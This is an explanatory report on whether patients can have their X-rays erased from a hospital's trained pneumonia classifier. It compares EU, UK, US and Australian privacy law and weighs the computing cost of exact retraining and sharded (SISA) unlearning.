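CNIL accepts in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) that developers usually cannot trace one person's data through a neural network. If a controller can demonstrate that it is unable to identify the person in the model, it may reply that it cannot do so, under Article 11 of the GDPR. It should still let the person supply more information, such as an image. CNIL suggests first looking for the person in the training data, then testing whether the model memorised their data, for instance with a membership inference attack. If the controller cannot rule out memorisation, CNIL recommends telling the person.

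Patients are in a harder position under guidance from the British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). According to the ICO's *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?*, a controller may be unable to tell whether a request about leaked data has any basis unless the person presents evidence that someone could infer their data from the model. A patient cannot realistically produce that evidence for a hospital's classifier. However, the ICO expects controllers to check regularly, using current techniques, whether their models leak data, and the hospital group has everything it needs to do so.

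A thorough check for traces of a patient could cost more than granting the removal request, because auditing individual patients takes many models, whereas retraining without the patient takes one training run. A single audit covers every patient, but a hospital group that has received only one request may still find it cheaper to retrain than to prove that the patient left no trace.

### Three meanings of consent

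Even if the classifier contains the patient's data, the patient needs a ground for erasure. Withdrawing consent is the most obvious one, but hospitals use the word "consent" for several agreements, and withdrawing from one does not cancel the others.

*Consent to treatment* is agreement to an examination, such as an X-ray. *Consent to research* is agreement to take part in a study. *Consent as a legal basis* is one of the justifications the GDPR allows for using personal data, along with others such as a task in the public interest or the organisation's legitimate interests. Health data needs a second justification, such as explicit consent, medical care or scientific research. Public hospitals and universities often rely on the public interest, even for studies whose participants signed a consent form. In those cases, leaving the study does not remove the legal basis for using a participant's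 data.

| What the patient does | What follows | Ground for erasure? |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraws consent to treatment | The hospital stops the examination or treatment | No, and the medical record stays |
| Leaves a research study | The researchers do what the study promised, which may include destroying the data | Depends on the legal basis for using the data |
| Withdraws consent that served as the legal basis | The organisation stops the uses that relied on it | Yes, unless another legal basis applies |
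| Objects to use in the public interest or for legitimate interests | The organisation stops, unless it has compelling reasons to continue | Yes, if the objection succeeds |
| Shows that the organisation used the data unlawfully | The organisation has to stop the unlawful use | Yes |

If the hospital group relied on consent as its legal basis, a patient's withdrawal of consent does not make the original training unlawful, because the GDPR protects earlier processing based on valid consent. The hospital group could argue that the training is over and that the patient's request concerns only the images.

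That argument works if the classifier is anonymous. If the classifier contains the patient's data, storing and running it is arguably a continuing use of that data, and the hospital group would need another legal basis for it. This is the best argument for extending Article 17 to the weights.

CNIL accepts that an organisation need not keep names or other identifiers just so that people can withdraw later, provided it explained the consequences before they consented. That explanation could include the cases where their data can't be erased from a model. The hospital group can no longer add this to the consent form for patients whose X-rays are already in the training set.

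### When can the hospital refuse?

Article 17 has exceptions for legal obligations, public health, scientific research and legal claims, among other things. The hospital group has to consider them separately for the archive, the training set and the classifier.

A hospital can normally refuse to delete the original X-rays from the archive, because it has a legal duty to keep medical records for a set period. The patient's withdrawal does not change that duty.

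A refusal would be much harder to justify for the copies in the training set. The research exception applies only if erasure would make the research impossible or seriously impair it, and removing six of 200,000 images would hardly do that. The ICO similarly reasons that a developer is unlikely to be justified in keeping one person's data, because it will usually have enough from other people.

The ICO makes an exception for organisations that use the data under a legal obligation or for a public task. It thinks neither is likely to be the legal basis for training AI, but its guidance covers every industry, and a public hospital has a stronger case than most organisations for claiming a public task.

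The hospital group could argue for keeping the classifier because researchers have published a study of this exact version, and others couldn't check the results without it. This is a reasonable argument for keeping a locked copy, but not for doctors continuing to use it. The public-health exception requires the use to be necessary, and the hospital group would have difficulty showing this because a classifier retrained without six images would probably diagnose just as well.

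These arguments are much stronger when a departing hospital supplied the only cases of some disease, because a regulator would then have to weigh the harm to future patients.

### What if retraining costs too much?

CNIL and the ICO agree that people may have rights over a model that contains their data, but they differ on how much weight to give the cost.

CNIL says openly that the cost may justify a refusal. On one side, the controller considers how sensitive the data is and what harm disclosure would cause. On the other, it considers how feasible the remedy is and what it would cost in computing, staff, money and environmental damage. CNIL gives two contrasting examples:

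- A public figure asks the developer of a large language model to erase them. The model learned from public sources and gives accurate information about the person's official role, and retraining would be extremely expensive. The developer may in principle refuse.
- A model that helps insurers learned from real claims, and its answers reveal how much one person received in a settlement. The developer must in principle offer a solution.

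The pneumonia classifier falls between them. It was trained on confidential health data, as the insurance model was on confidential claims, and retraining it should be far cheaper than retraining a large language model. But it does not output anyone's details, and the risk to a patient with an ordinary chest image is very small. A hospital group that refused to retrain it because of the cost would need actual figures, and the group's case would be weak if it already retrained the classifier every few months for other reasons.

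CNIL regards retraining as the most effective remedy and lets developers handle several requests in one run. The controller normally has one month to answer a request, and may take two more if the request is complex, as long as it informs the person. After retraining, the developer must give users the new version, and CNIL encourages developers to have users delete or replace old versions. If the next training run is too far away, or retraining would be disproportionate, CNIL recommends filters that block personal data in a system's output, provided they are robust.

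Filters make sense for a chatbot that might repeat someone's address, but a classifier outputs a probability about the patient being examined, so there is nothing comparable to block. The hospital group could program the system to reject the withdrawn patient's X-rays, but then it would have to store a way to recognise them, and the patient might be unable to benefit from the classifier in future. CNIL also warns that a blacklist can change the pattern of outputs in a way that helps an attacker identify the people on it.

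The ICO is more sceptical of filters. Its *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models*, part of the *Response to the consultation series on generative AI* (2024), points out that they may not be sufficient because the data stays in the model. Developers had told the consultation that retraining was impractical, and many respondents described machine unlearning as theoretically possible but of no current practical use. The ICO replied that it had received no clear and verifiable evidence of practical measures that would let people exercise their rights. If a trained model contains personal data, the ICO expects controllers to have some way of meeting requests about the model itself.

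The ICO's older *Guidance on AI and Data Protection* (2023) separates models that contain training records by design from those that leak them by accident. For example, a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, stores some of its training examples to work. The ICO says a controller may have to retrain or delete the model to erase one of them. For accidental leaks, which are the likely problem in an imaging network, it acknowledges that erasure may be difficult or impossible.

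This part of the ICO's advice has no equivalent of CNIL's balance between cost and harm, and the ICO tells controllers not to dismiss a request as excessive merely because AI makes it harder to fulfil. A British hospital that refused to retrain a model because of the cost would therefore have less official guidance to cite than a French one.

CNIL also warns that as unlearning methods improve, controllers may have to grant requests that they can justifiably refuse today. The hospital group should therefore keep a record of refused requests and reconsider them when better methods become available.

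### What can an authority order?

The EDPB also says that if developers trained a model on personal data unlawfully, an authority may fine them, temporarily restrict their use of the data, or order them to erase the part of the dataset they had no right to use. If that is not possible, it may order them to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both. The order has to be proportionate, so the authority may consider the risk to the people concerned, the seriousness of the breach, the amount of data, what is technically and financially feasible, and whether retraining would remedy the breach.

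These powers are aimed at cases where permission was missing from the start. The opinion does not deal directly with a patient who withdraws from a lawfully trained classifier. But if the hospital group kept using that patient's data with no remaining legal basis, the continued use could be unlawful and expose the group to similar orders.

If the classifier contains personal data, each hospital that obtained it from someone else is responsible for its own use of it, and the EDPB expects the hospital to check where the training data came from and whether an authority or court has found a breach. The developer may also have to notify these hospitals when it erases data, so it needs to know who has a copy.

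In the EDPB's view, if a developer makes a model anonymous before anyone uses it, the GDPR no longer applies to running the model, and unlawful training does not make its later use unlawful. An authority can still punish the training itself, and the developer has to prove that the model is anonymous. The EDPB mentions unlearning only briefly, among voluntary measures that could help a developer justify relying on its legitimate interests, and does not say whether unlearning would satisfy an erasure request.

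If someone extracts personal data from a model that its developer believed was anonymous, CNIL expects the developer to investigate whether a data breach has occurred and, if the breach puts people at risk, to report it within 72 hours. CNIL may then require the developer to retrain or withdraw the model. It does not automatically blame a developer who tested the model properly and could not have foreseen the new attack.

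### Rules that are still changing

British regulations in force from 12 May 2026 require the ICO to write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions (Burges Salmon, *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms*, 2026). The ICO (2026) listed the code among its work for 2026/27 and had not finalised it by August. Arnold & Porter predicts in *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) that the code will become the ICO's benchmark for good practice. Fines for breaches can reach £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

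In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR and the AI Act in a package called the Digital Omnibus. One proposed GDPR provision covered sensitive data that ends up in a training set or model despite the developer's efforts to keep it out. The developer would have to remove the data or, if that took disproportionate effort, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. Developers of imaging models collect health data deliberately, so they could not easily rely on this provision. An organisation that receives an erasure request should check which text is in force on that date.

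### Opting out of the European Health Data Space

The European Union's regulation on the European Health Data Space creates a separate right that covers only future uses of health records, not models already trained. The regulation lets researchers and companies apply to use health records for purposes other than the patient's own care. Under Article 71, anyone can opt out of this *secondary use* at any time, without giving a reason, and can later change their mind. The rules on secondary use generally apply from March 2029.

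National bodies will issue permits to use the data. If a patient opts out, their identifiable data can't be used under permits approved afterwards, but it can still be used under permits already approved. A permit can last ten years, with one extension of up to ten more. If a national body approved a permit on 1 June 2029 and a patient opted out the next day, researchers could in principle continue to use the patient's X-rays until 2049, and train new models on them if the permit allowed it.

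Misek, Bencze and colleagues (2026) explain the reason for this rule in *D8.1 Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies on implementing opt-out*, a non-binding guideline from an EU-funded project. If people could remove their data retroactively, the dataset behind a study would change after the analysis, and nobody could check the results. Porter and colleagues add that the rule exists partly because it is difficult to trace and remove someone's contribution once a model exists.

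The opt-out also has limits for future data. Countries may create exceptions for important public-health work and research, and an opt-out in one country does not automatically apply in another. The opt-out covers only data that researchers obtain through the new system, so it would not stop the hospital group from training a classifier on its own archive under the GDPR.

Opting out and objecting under the GDPR are separate rights, and using one does not count as using the other. Misek and colleagues expect that many patients will ask a hospital not to use their data beyond their care, without knowing which right they mean. The hospital will have to work out whether to treat the request as an opt-out, an objection or both. A patient who wants their data's influence removed from an existing model would have to rely on the GDPR.

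The regulation may nevertheless prevent some problems with future models. Researchers must work inside a secure computing environment and may download only non-personal data from it. If the national bodies apply this rule to model weights, a developer will have to show that a model is anonymous before taking it out. A developer who can't show this could retrain the model while the images are still available and before any hospital has installed it.

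## What can patients demand in the United States and Australia?

In both countries, patients can sometimes stop a hospital from using their scans in future, but can rarely make it change a model it has already trained. The main US health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), gives patients no right to erasure. It lets them withdraw written permission, but this doesn't affect anything the hospital has already done relying on that permission. California and Washington give people deletion rights, but exempt most hospital data. In Australia, the privacy regulator accepted in 2025 that a radiology company could share scans for AI training without asking patients, because the company had first removed enough identifying detail.

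### HIPAA and the right to be forgotten

Technical papers on unlearning often describe HIPAA incorrectly. *GRIN+* (Huang and Wang, 2026) states that the GDPR and HIPAA both grant patients a "Right to be Forgotten". *A unified method to revoke the private data of patients* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2023) adds that such laws require organisations to remove a patient's information from trained models as well as from storage. Both claims are wrong about HIPAA, though the claim about models is at least arguable in Europe. These errors don't affect the papers' experiments, but a US hospital that relied on them would misunderstand its duties.

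HIPAA's Privacy Rule applies to hospitals, most other healthcare providers and health insurers, and the vendors that handle patient data for them. The US government's page *Your Health Information Rights* lists patients' rights to see their health information, have it corrected and get an account of who has received it. A patient can therefore ask a hospital to correct an X-ray report, but not to erase the X-ray.

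Vendors' rules follow the same pattern. According to the eCFR, the official online text of US federal regulations, a vendor's contract must require it to help with requests for access, correction and an account of disclosures. The vendor must also return or destroy the data when the contract ends, if feasible. This duty to return or destroy covers data kept "in any form", so a hospital could argue that it applies to a model that has memorised patients' data. But the vendor owes the duty to the hospital, and a patient can't invoke it.

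### Revoking an authorisation

HIPAA requires a patient's signed permission, called an *authorisation*, for any use of their data that the Privacy Rule doesn't otherwise allow. Under section 164.508, the patient can revoke it in writing at any time, except to the extent that the hospital "has taken action in reliance thereon".

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which enforces HIPAA, explains the exception in its *Guidance on HIPAA and Individual Authorization of Uses and Disclosures* (2018). After a revocation, the hospital can't disclose any more of the patient's data for research on the basis of that authorisation. It can keep using data it already has as far as the integrity of the research requires, for example to account for the patient's withdrawal, investigate misconduct or report adverse events. In an older answer to researchers, HHS also allows the hospital to include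 the data in an application to market a product. The hospital can't use information gathered after the revocation for its research.

None of this guidance mentions trained models. Training that finished before the revocation looks like a clear case of action in reliance. Training a new version on the same X-rays afterwards is much harder to justify. HHS's examples are mostly about keeping an honest record of a study, and a study of 60,000 patients would remain sound without one of them. A cautious hospital would leave the patient's images out of the training data for the next version.

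Revoking an authorisation also has little effect on data that has already left the hospital. National Law Review's *HHS Office for Civil Rights Issues Updated HIPAA and Research Guidance* notes that a recipient not covered by HIPAA can keep using data it received under the authorisation. The hospital doesn't have to ask for the data back either, according to Revenue Cycle Advisor's *Revoking authorization for disclosure* (2021). If a hospital sent X-rays to an AI company under an authorisation, the company could keep them unless its contract or another law prevented it.

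A patient who revokes an authorisation should write to the hospital as well as the researcher. HHS gives the example of a heart researcher who is not covered by HIPAA, collects patients' authorisations and presents them to their doctors. If a patient revokes by writing only to the researcher, the doctors may not know and can lawfully keep sending records.

Many patients have nothing to revoke, because the hospital never needed their authorisation. The Privacy Rule lets a hospital use patient data for treatment, payment and "health care operations", which include assessing and improving the quality of care. A hospital that built a classifier purely to improve its own service might rely on this permission. But if it designed the project to produce generalisable knowledge, the work would count as research under HIPAA.

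Even when research requires a patient's authorisation, an ethics board or privacy board can waive it. The board must find that the risk to privacy is minimal and that the researchers couldn't practicably do the work without the waiver or the data. The researchers also need a plan to destroy identifiers as early as possible, unless there is a good reason to keep them. Destroying identifiers can make it harder to remove a patient's data later.

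### What de-identification does to a later request

A hospital doesn't need a patient's authorisation to de-identify their data. Once it has done so, HIPAA no longer applies to the de-identified copy, and revoking an authorisation has no effect on that copy.

The hospital can de-identify patient data by either of two methods. In the first, a qualified expert determines that the risk of an expected recipient identifying a patient is very small, even with other reasonably available information, and documents the analysis. In the second, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, medical record numbers and any date more precise than a year. It must also have no actual knowledge that someone could identify a patient from the remaining data.

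Chest X-rays are hard to assess under the second method, which lists 18 identifiers to remove. The list includes biometric identifiers and any other "unique identifying number, characteristic, or code", and a network can recognise a patient from the anatomy in a chest X-ray. A patient could argue that the ribs and lungs in the image are an identifier. The hospital could reply that a match reveals a name only to someone who already has a named X-ray of that patient. That reply is stronger under the expert method, which is based on the realistic risk of identification, than under the list.

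Hospitals can de-identify images in a way that still allows later removal. The Privacy Rule lets a hospital label each de-identified image with a code and keep the key, provided that the code isn't derived from information about the patient and the hospital doesn't disclose how to reverse it. A random number would qualify. With the key, the hospital could find a patient's images years later and delete them from the training set. HIPAA doesn't require hospitals to keep a key, so whether removal is practical usually depends on a choice the hospital made long before any patient asked.

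### Leaving a research study

The Common Rule protects people who take part in research that US federal agencies conduct or fund. *Withdrawal of Subjects from Research Guidance* (HHS, 2010) explains that when a participant leaves a study completely, researchers must stop contacting them for data and stop collecting new identifiable information, including from their medical records. They may keep and analyse the data they already have, even if it identifies the participant.

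After a participant leaves, any analysis of their data has to stay within the plan that the ethics board approved. If the plan describes training a pneumonia classifier, researchers can still train it on the participant's X-rays. Adapting the classifier to find lung cancer might be outside the plan. Researchers may also choose to destroy the data at the participant's request, which HHS says it does not want to discourage. HHS recommends that consent forms tell participants what will happen to their data if they leave.

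If a participant leaves a study without revoking their HIPAA authorisation, the researchers can complete all the approved analysis. If the participant also revokes the authorisation in writing, and HIPAA covers the research, the analysis may continue only as far as necessary to protect the study's integrity. Neither step helps much if the researchers worked only with images they couldn't readily link to anyone, because the Common Rule generally doesn't treat such work as research on human subjects.

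The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices in the US, is stricter about keeping data. Its policy for clinical trials (FDA, 2008) is that data collected before a participant withdraws "may not be removed" from the study database. The policy covers trials of devices, which can include diagnostic software. The University of Utah IRB's *Withdrawing from FDA-Regulated Clinical Trials* tells the university's researchers that consent forms must not offer participants the option of having their data removed.

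The FDA mainly worries that participants who had a bad experience are more likely to leave, and that removing their data would make a product look better than it is. A company could also encourage participants whose data hurt its results to withdraw. Suppose a trial includes 200 patients with pneumonia and the classifier detects 180 of them, or 90%. If ten of the 20 patients it missed had their data removed, the classifier would appear to detect 180 of 190, or about 95%.

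This argument is strong for X-rays used to test a classifier but much weaker for those used to train it. A developer who removes six training images, retrains the classifier and tests it on the full test set hasn't hidden any of the classifier's errors. Developers also often train on archived images before any trial begins, and those images may not be trial data. If they are, they have to stay in the study database, but the guidance doesn't require the developer to train the next version on them.

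### Deletion rights in California and Washington

The California Consumer Privacy Act gives people the right to ask a business to delete personal information it has collected, as LegiPlex's *California Assembly Bill AB874* (2019) summarises. The Act applies to for-profit companies above certain thresholds, so it generally doesn't cover public or charitable hospitals.

An amendment, AB 1008, extended the act to trained models. Francis, Do and Gray report in *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?* that it expands the definition of personal information to include "abstract digital formats", including AI systems "capable of outputting personal information". The amendment took effect on 1 January 2025, according to EPIC's *California Legislative Session Roundup*.

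Francis and colleagues explain that the amendment targets generative AI and is ambiguously worded. Even if a membership inference attack on the pneumonia classifier succeeded, it is doubtful that the classifier would have "output" the training patient's information. The wording better fits an image generator, particularly one that produces near copies of real patients' scans.

This question will seldom arise for patients of a Californian hospital, because the act exempts medical information covered by the state's medical confidentiality law and protected health information that a hospital or its vendor collects under HIPAA (Justia, *CA Civ Code § 1798.146*, 2023). A 2020 law, AB 713, added an exemption for patient data de-identified to the HIPAA standard, according to the National Law Review. HIPAA Journal lists further exemptions for research that follows the Common Rule or the FDA's rules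 on human subjects. The act therefore exempts both an X-ray in a hospital archive, which HIPAA protects, and the de-identified copy in a training set, which HIPAA no longer protects.

Washington's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, was written for health data outside HIPAA, such as data held by apps and websites. It covers small businesses and non-profit organisations as well as large companies. When someone requests deletion, the organisation must also remove their data from archives and backups and pass the request on to everyone it shared the data with. The act doesn't specify whether deletion extends to models trained on the data. It has exemptions similar to California's for HIPAA-protected data, data de-identified to the HIPAA standard and research under the federal rules.

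These laws could help someone who uploaded a photograph of a mole to a skin-checking app, provided that the app's maker is outside HIPAA and the state exemptions. The person could have the photograph deleted, and in California could at least argue about the model. (The Federal Trade Commission has ordered some companies to delete models built on improperly used data, but an individual can't demand such an order.)

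### Australia and the I-MED inquiry

I-MED is Australia's largest diagnostic imaging network, with 250 clinics and more than six million procedures a year. In September 2024, journalists reported that it had given patients' scans to Annalise.ai to train diagnostic models. Annalise.ai was then a joint venture between I-MED and the AI company Harrison.ai. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the country's privacy regulator, began questioning the companies the day after the report.

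The OAIC's *Report into preliminary inquiries of I-MED* (2025) confirms that I-MED shared patient data without telling the patients or asking for their consent. Between April 2020 and January 2022, it shared somewhat fewer than 30 million studies (complete imaging sessions), including X-rays, CT scans and ultrasounds, along with a similar number of radiologists' reports. A briefing released by Australia's medical device regulator, the TGA (2026), notes that the chest X-ray tool also used images from other sources. The tool was trained on more than 800,000 images, according to InnovationAus' *Privacy regulator clears I-MED over consent-free sharing with AI startup*.

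Australian law generally lets an organisation use personal information only for the purpose it was collected for, unless the person consents or an exception applies. For health information, the main exception requires the new purpose to be directly related to the original one. I-MED argued that it did not need to notify patients or get their consent because the scans were no longer personal information when it shared them.

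Before sharing the data, I-MED:

- separated it from the original dataset and scanned the records with text-recognition software
- replaced patient numbers, names, addresses and phone numbers with codes computed from them, a technique called hashing
- moved dates at random within a set number of years
- merged some details into broad groups so that unusual patients would not stand out
- blacked out text in and around the edges of the images.

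I-MED's contract also prohibited Annalise.ai from doing anything that would make patients identifiable or from passing the data on. Annalise.ai had to store the data securely and report any personal information it received by mistake. It reported a very small number of such mistakes, and the companies then deleted or de-identified the material.

The Privacy Commissioner, Carly Kind, accepted I-MED's argument and took no action. Under the OAIC's test, information is no longer personal if identifying someone from it is so impractical that it will almost certainly not happen, even if it is technically possible. Kind concluded that I-MED had reduced the risk enough, though not to zero. Since the scans were not personal information, she did not have to decide whether training an AI model is directly related to taking a patient's X-ray. So a company that shares identifiable scans can't rely on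 this outcome to avoid asking for consent.

The outcome also does not fully clear I-MED. According to the OAIC's *Statement on closure of preliminary inquiries with I-MED, Harrison.ai and Annalise*, the regulator's staff reviewed samples that the companies supplied, but the regulator never opened a formal investigation or compelled anyone to produce documents. The OAIC says the case is not an endorsement of I-MED's practices, and the Commissioner could still investigate them.

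The report covers the data that went into the model, but not whether the trained model memorised any patients or whether someone could recognise patients from their anatomy. The risk of recognition was probably low while the scans stayed in a secure environment under that contract, but publishing them would have raised it.

The safeguards would complicate a later request for removal. Annalise.ai's contract prohibited it from making patients identifiable, so it could hardly search for one by name. If I-MED had kept the means to recompute the patient's code, it might be able to tell Annalise.ai which records to delete. But at the time of the inquiry, Australia's Privacy Act had no general right to erasure, so a patient could not have insisted on deletion.

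### What the withdrawn patient could obtain

If the hospital group in the running example were in the United States or Australia, what the patient could demand would depend mainly on how the six X-rays had reached the training set. Whatever the route, the hospital would not have to delete the originals from the medical record.

| How the group obtained or used the X-rays | Training copies of the six X-rays | The classifier already in use | The next version |
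|---|---|---|---|
| US, with a signed HIPAA authorisation | The patient can stop most further research use | No right to have it changed | The group should probably leave them out |
| US, with a waiver or as part of health care operations | The patient has no authorisation to revoke | No right to have it changed | The group may use them within the same limits |
| US, de-identified before training | HIPAA no longer applies | No right to have it changed | The group may use them |
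| US, in a federally funded study that the patient leaves without revoking an authorisation | Researchers may keep them | No right to have it changed | Researchers may use them if the approved plan allows it |
| US, as data in an FDA-regulated trial | They must stay in the study database | No right to have it changed | The developer may leave them out |
| Australia, de-identified as I-MED's scans were | The Privacy Act no longer applies | No right to have it changed | The group may use them |

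State law would change little for this patient, since the group is a healthcare provider and the exemptions would cover its X-rays.

The patient can still ask for the images to be removed. HIPAA allows hospitals to use data for research but doesn't require them to, and HHS lets researchers outside FDA-regulated trials destroy a participant's data on request. The group could easily leave the six images out of its next scheduled training run if it can still find them. The consent form may also help, because a study may have promised more than the law requires. If the form said that researchers would destroy the data and stop all further use after a withdrawal, the patient would have a much stronger argument than HIPAA provides, although the parties might still disagree about whether "data" includes the model's weights.

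## How can a patient be removed exactly, and what does it cost?

Removing a patient exactly means retraining the model without that patient's images. For a chest X-ray classifier like the hospital group's, this takes hours of computing, so retraining is practical for models of this kind, despite the common claim that it isn't. It is less practical for the largest imaging models, which take thousands of processor-hours, and for models that many hospitals train together. Developers who expect many requests can reduce the computing each removal takes by training separate models on separate groups of patients, but the combined result is often less accurate, especially for rare diseases.

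### Retraining without the patient

The hospital group would delete the six X-rays and their labels, then run the original training procedure on the 199,994 images that remain. It can do this only if it kept enough from the original run:

- the training and validation images and labels, with a code that links each image to a patient
- the training program, the software versions and the settings, such as the step size and the number of passes through the data
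- the starting weights, if training began from an existing model instead of random numbers.

Any images of the patient in the validation set also have to be removed, because developers use that set to pick the best version of the model. Developers usually choose the training settings by trying many combinations (Knolle and colleagues tried 50 for each dataset), so the patient's images may have slightly influenced that choice too. Repeating the search would remove this influence but could take 50 times as much computation. Deletion is defined relative to a given training procedure, so the group can reasonably treat the old settings as part of that procedure and reuse them.

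The retrained classifier will also differ from the old one for reasons unrelated to the patient. These include the random starting weights and image order, and Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) describe others in *Machine Unlearning*. Parallel processors may finish their calculations in a different order each time. Small differences grow as training continues, and a network can end up with many different sets of weights that fit the data about equally well. Reusing the same random numbers doesn't fully solve this, because removing even one image changes which images share a batch.

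These differences can be larger than the effect of removing a patient. When Chen and Shu retrained their classifiers with three sets of random numbers, accuracy on the remaining hospitals' images typically varied by 0.004 to 0.030, depending on the dataset. Removing six images out of 200,000 would probably change accuracy by much less. The group therefore can't prove removal by comparing the old and new weights. Its evidence is the record of the new run, which shows that the patient's images were not in the training data.

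### Is retraining really impractical?

Porter and colleagues write that retraining can take days or weeks on specialised hardware, which they call prohibitive for large models. Published training times support their claim for some imaging models but not for ordinary classifiers.

Knolle and colleagues estimate that reproducing their whole patient audit would take about 900 hours on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU). The audit involved at least 1,400 models, so each would take under 40 minutes on average, but the models were small and most of the images were only 64 by 64 pixels.

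Training on higher-resolution images takes longer, but still hours rather than days. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) reports that one complete training run took about four hours on CheXpert, a dataset about the size of the hospital group's, with X-rays of 512 by 512 pixels. *When are radiology reports useful for training medical image classifiers?* (2025) built chest X-ray classifiers on top of ready-made image models. None of its experiments ran for more than eight hours, and most took less than four. The researchers mainly used the T4, a modest GPU from 2018.

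Doubling the width and height of the images to 1024 pixels quadruples the number of pixels to process, which suggests the four-hour run would take about 16 hours. One GPU can still be enough. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) reports training at that size on a single L40S with three datasets, including MIMIC-CXR.

Removing a patient exactly takes much more computation for *foundation models*, which developers train on very large datasets so that others can adapt them to many tasks. This computation is usually measured in GPU-hours (one processor running for an hour).

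- *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models* (2025) describes further training of two existing models on 3.5 million chest X-rays paired with reports. Each run took about 41 hours on 32 H100 GPUs, or roughly 1,300 GPU-hours. With 100,000 pairs, it took about 37 GPU-hours.
- *A 3D foundation model unifying CT interpretation and segmentation* (2026) gives about 3,500 and 4,500 GPU-hours for two versions of a model that interprets CT scans. On the 16 H100s used for each, that is about nine and 12 days.

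At an assumed GPU rental price of $3 an hour, the four-hour chest X-ray run would cost $12 and the larger CT model $13,500. For the classifier, staff time and testing the new version before doctors use it would each probably cost more than the computing. A company that sells the CT model to many hospitals could afford to pay $13,500 once, but not again for every patient who withdraws.

Most imaging foundation models are also smaller than the CT models. *Vision Foundation Models in Radiology* (2026), a review of published models, found that 31% of the studies used a single GPU for training and 49% used several, typically two to eight.

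Retraining a federated model requires every remaining hospital to take part again. In each round, the hospitals train on their own images and send back updated weights, and Chen and Shu's main classifiers needed 150 rounds. If one hospital has since closed or deleted its images, the others can't build the retrained reference model. Chen and Shu call retraining across many hospitals prohibitive, but they were able to retrain all their reference models on two GPUs because their hospitals were simulated and their models were small.

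Researchers often justify faster methods by how many times faster they are than retraining. In Chen and Shu's timings, one method was mostly slower than retraining, and the others were 15 to 107 times as fast. Such a speed-up could save a CT company thousands of GPU-hours, but it saves the hospital group less than four. Porter and colleagues therefore recommend retraining by default for small models, and for high-risk models where the number of requests allows it.

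### Sharded training

A developer who expects frequent requests can arrange the training data so that each patient affects only part of the model. Bourtoule and colleagues call their version SISA, which stands for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated. The hospital group could apply it like this:

1. *Shard.* Divide the 60,000 patients at random into 20 groups, called shards, of 3,000 patients and about 10,000 images each.
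2. *Isolate.* Train a separate classifier on each shard, and never pass weights or updates between them.
3. *Slice.* Divide each shard into, say, ten slices. Train on one slice and save the weights, add another slice, continue training and save again, until the classifier has trained on the whole shard.
4. *Aggregate.* When a new X-ray arrives, run all 20 classifiers and average their probabilities.

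If a patient withdraws, the group deletes the patient's images and finds the shard and slice that held them. It then retrains from the weights saved just before it added that slice. The other 19 classifiers stay as they are, because the patient's images never affected them. This is exact unlearning, because the same procedure could have produced the resulting model without the patient's data. The group also has to delete every set of weights it saved after adding the patient's slice.

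The group should put all of a patient's images in the same shard, and in the same slice within that shard. If it instead assigned the withdrawn patient's six X-rays to shards at random, they would land in 20 × (1 − 0.95^6) ≈ 5.3 different shards on average, and removing that patient would mean retraining about five classifiers.

The averaging step must not be trained on patient data either. Bourtoule and colleagues considered training an extra model to choose which classifier to rely on for each case, but that model might also need retraining after a removal request. They found that it improved accuracy too little to justify the possible retraining.

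### How much work sharding saves

With 20 equal shards, a single removal request takes one-twentieth as long as full training, or 12 minutes instead of four hours. Dividing each shard into R slices reduces the average to 2/3 + 1/(3R) of the shard's retraining time, so ten slices bring it down to 70%, or a little over eight minutes. Slicing can never save more than a third on average, because the patient may be in an early slice, and retraining then has to repeat nearly all of the shard's training.

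The saving shrinks when many patients withdraw. Each request has a 1 in 20 chance of falling in any given shard, so a shard escapes 30 random requests with probability 0.95^30, or about 21%. The expected number of shards to retrain is then

20 × (1 − 0.95^30) ≈ 15.7

The table shows how the cost grows, ignoring slices and the small reduction in data after each removal.

| Patients who withdraw | Shards retrained if handled together | Cost if handled together | Cost if handled one at a time |
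|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% of a full run | 5% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 23% | 25% |
| 10 | 8.0 | 40% | 50% |
| 30 | 15.7 | 79% | 150% |
| 60 | 19.1 | 95% | 300% |

Bourtoule and colleagues found that SISA saves time only when a batch has fewer than about three removal requests per shard. With 20 shards, the limit is about 60 requests, at which point the group would be retraining almost everything.

They argue that this matters little because real requests are rare, citing an estimate of about one request per million records. But that estimate is based on right-to-be-forgotten requests to Google, and patients may withdraw from a medical dataset at a very different rate after a data breach or a newspaper story.

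Batching requests helps whether or not the model has shards. If 30 patients withdrew over three months, retraining an ordinary classifier after each request would take 120 hours, while retraining once at the end would take four. With 20 shards, the same batch would take a little over three hours, so sharding would save less than one hour per quarter. Batching also means fewer new versions to test and install.

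The drawback is that patients have to wait. A group that retrains every quarter could miss the GDPR's deadline of one to three months for some requests unless it schedules runs around the oldest one. In the meantime, it can remove the patients' images from the training set so that no other project uses them.

### What small shards do to accuracy

Each classifier in the example learns from 10,000 images instead of 200,000, which makes it less accurate, and averaging the 20 classifiers only partly recovers the lost accuracy. In Bourtoule and colleagues' experiments, the drop in accuracy depended heavily on how hard the task was.

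With 20 shards and 50 slices, SISA lost less than two percentage points of accuracy on two simple tasks, predicting from shopping records and reading house numbers in photographs. It handled a batch of eight requests on the shopping task 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and a batch of 18 on the house-number task 2.45 times as fast. On ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 categories, the same setup was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 requests, and the share of photographs with the right category among the model's top five guesses fell by more than 19 percentage points.

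The researchers traced the loss to the number of examples of each category in each shard. ImageNet has about 1,280 photographs per category, so dividing it into 20 shards leaves about 64 per category in each. In a large X-ray collection, each shard would probably contain plenty of pneumonia cases but few cases of a rare disease.

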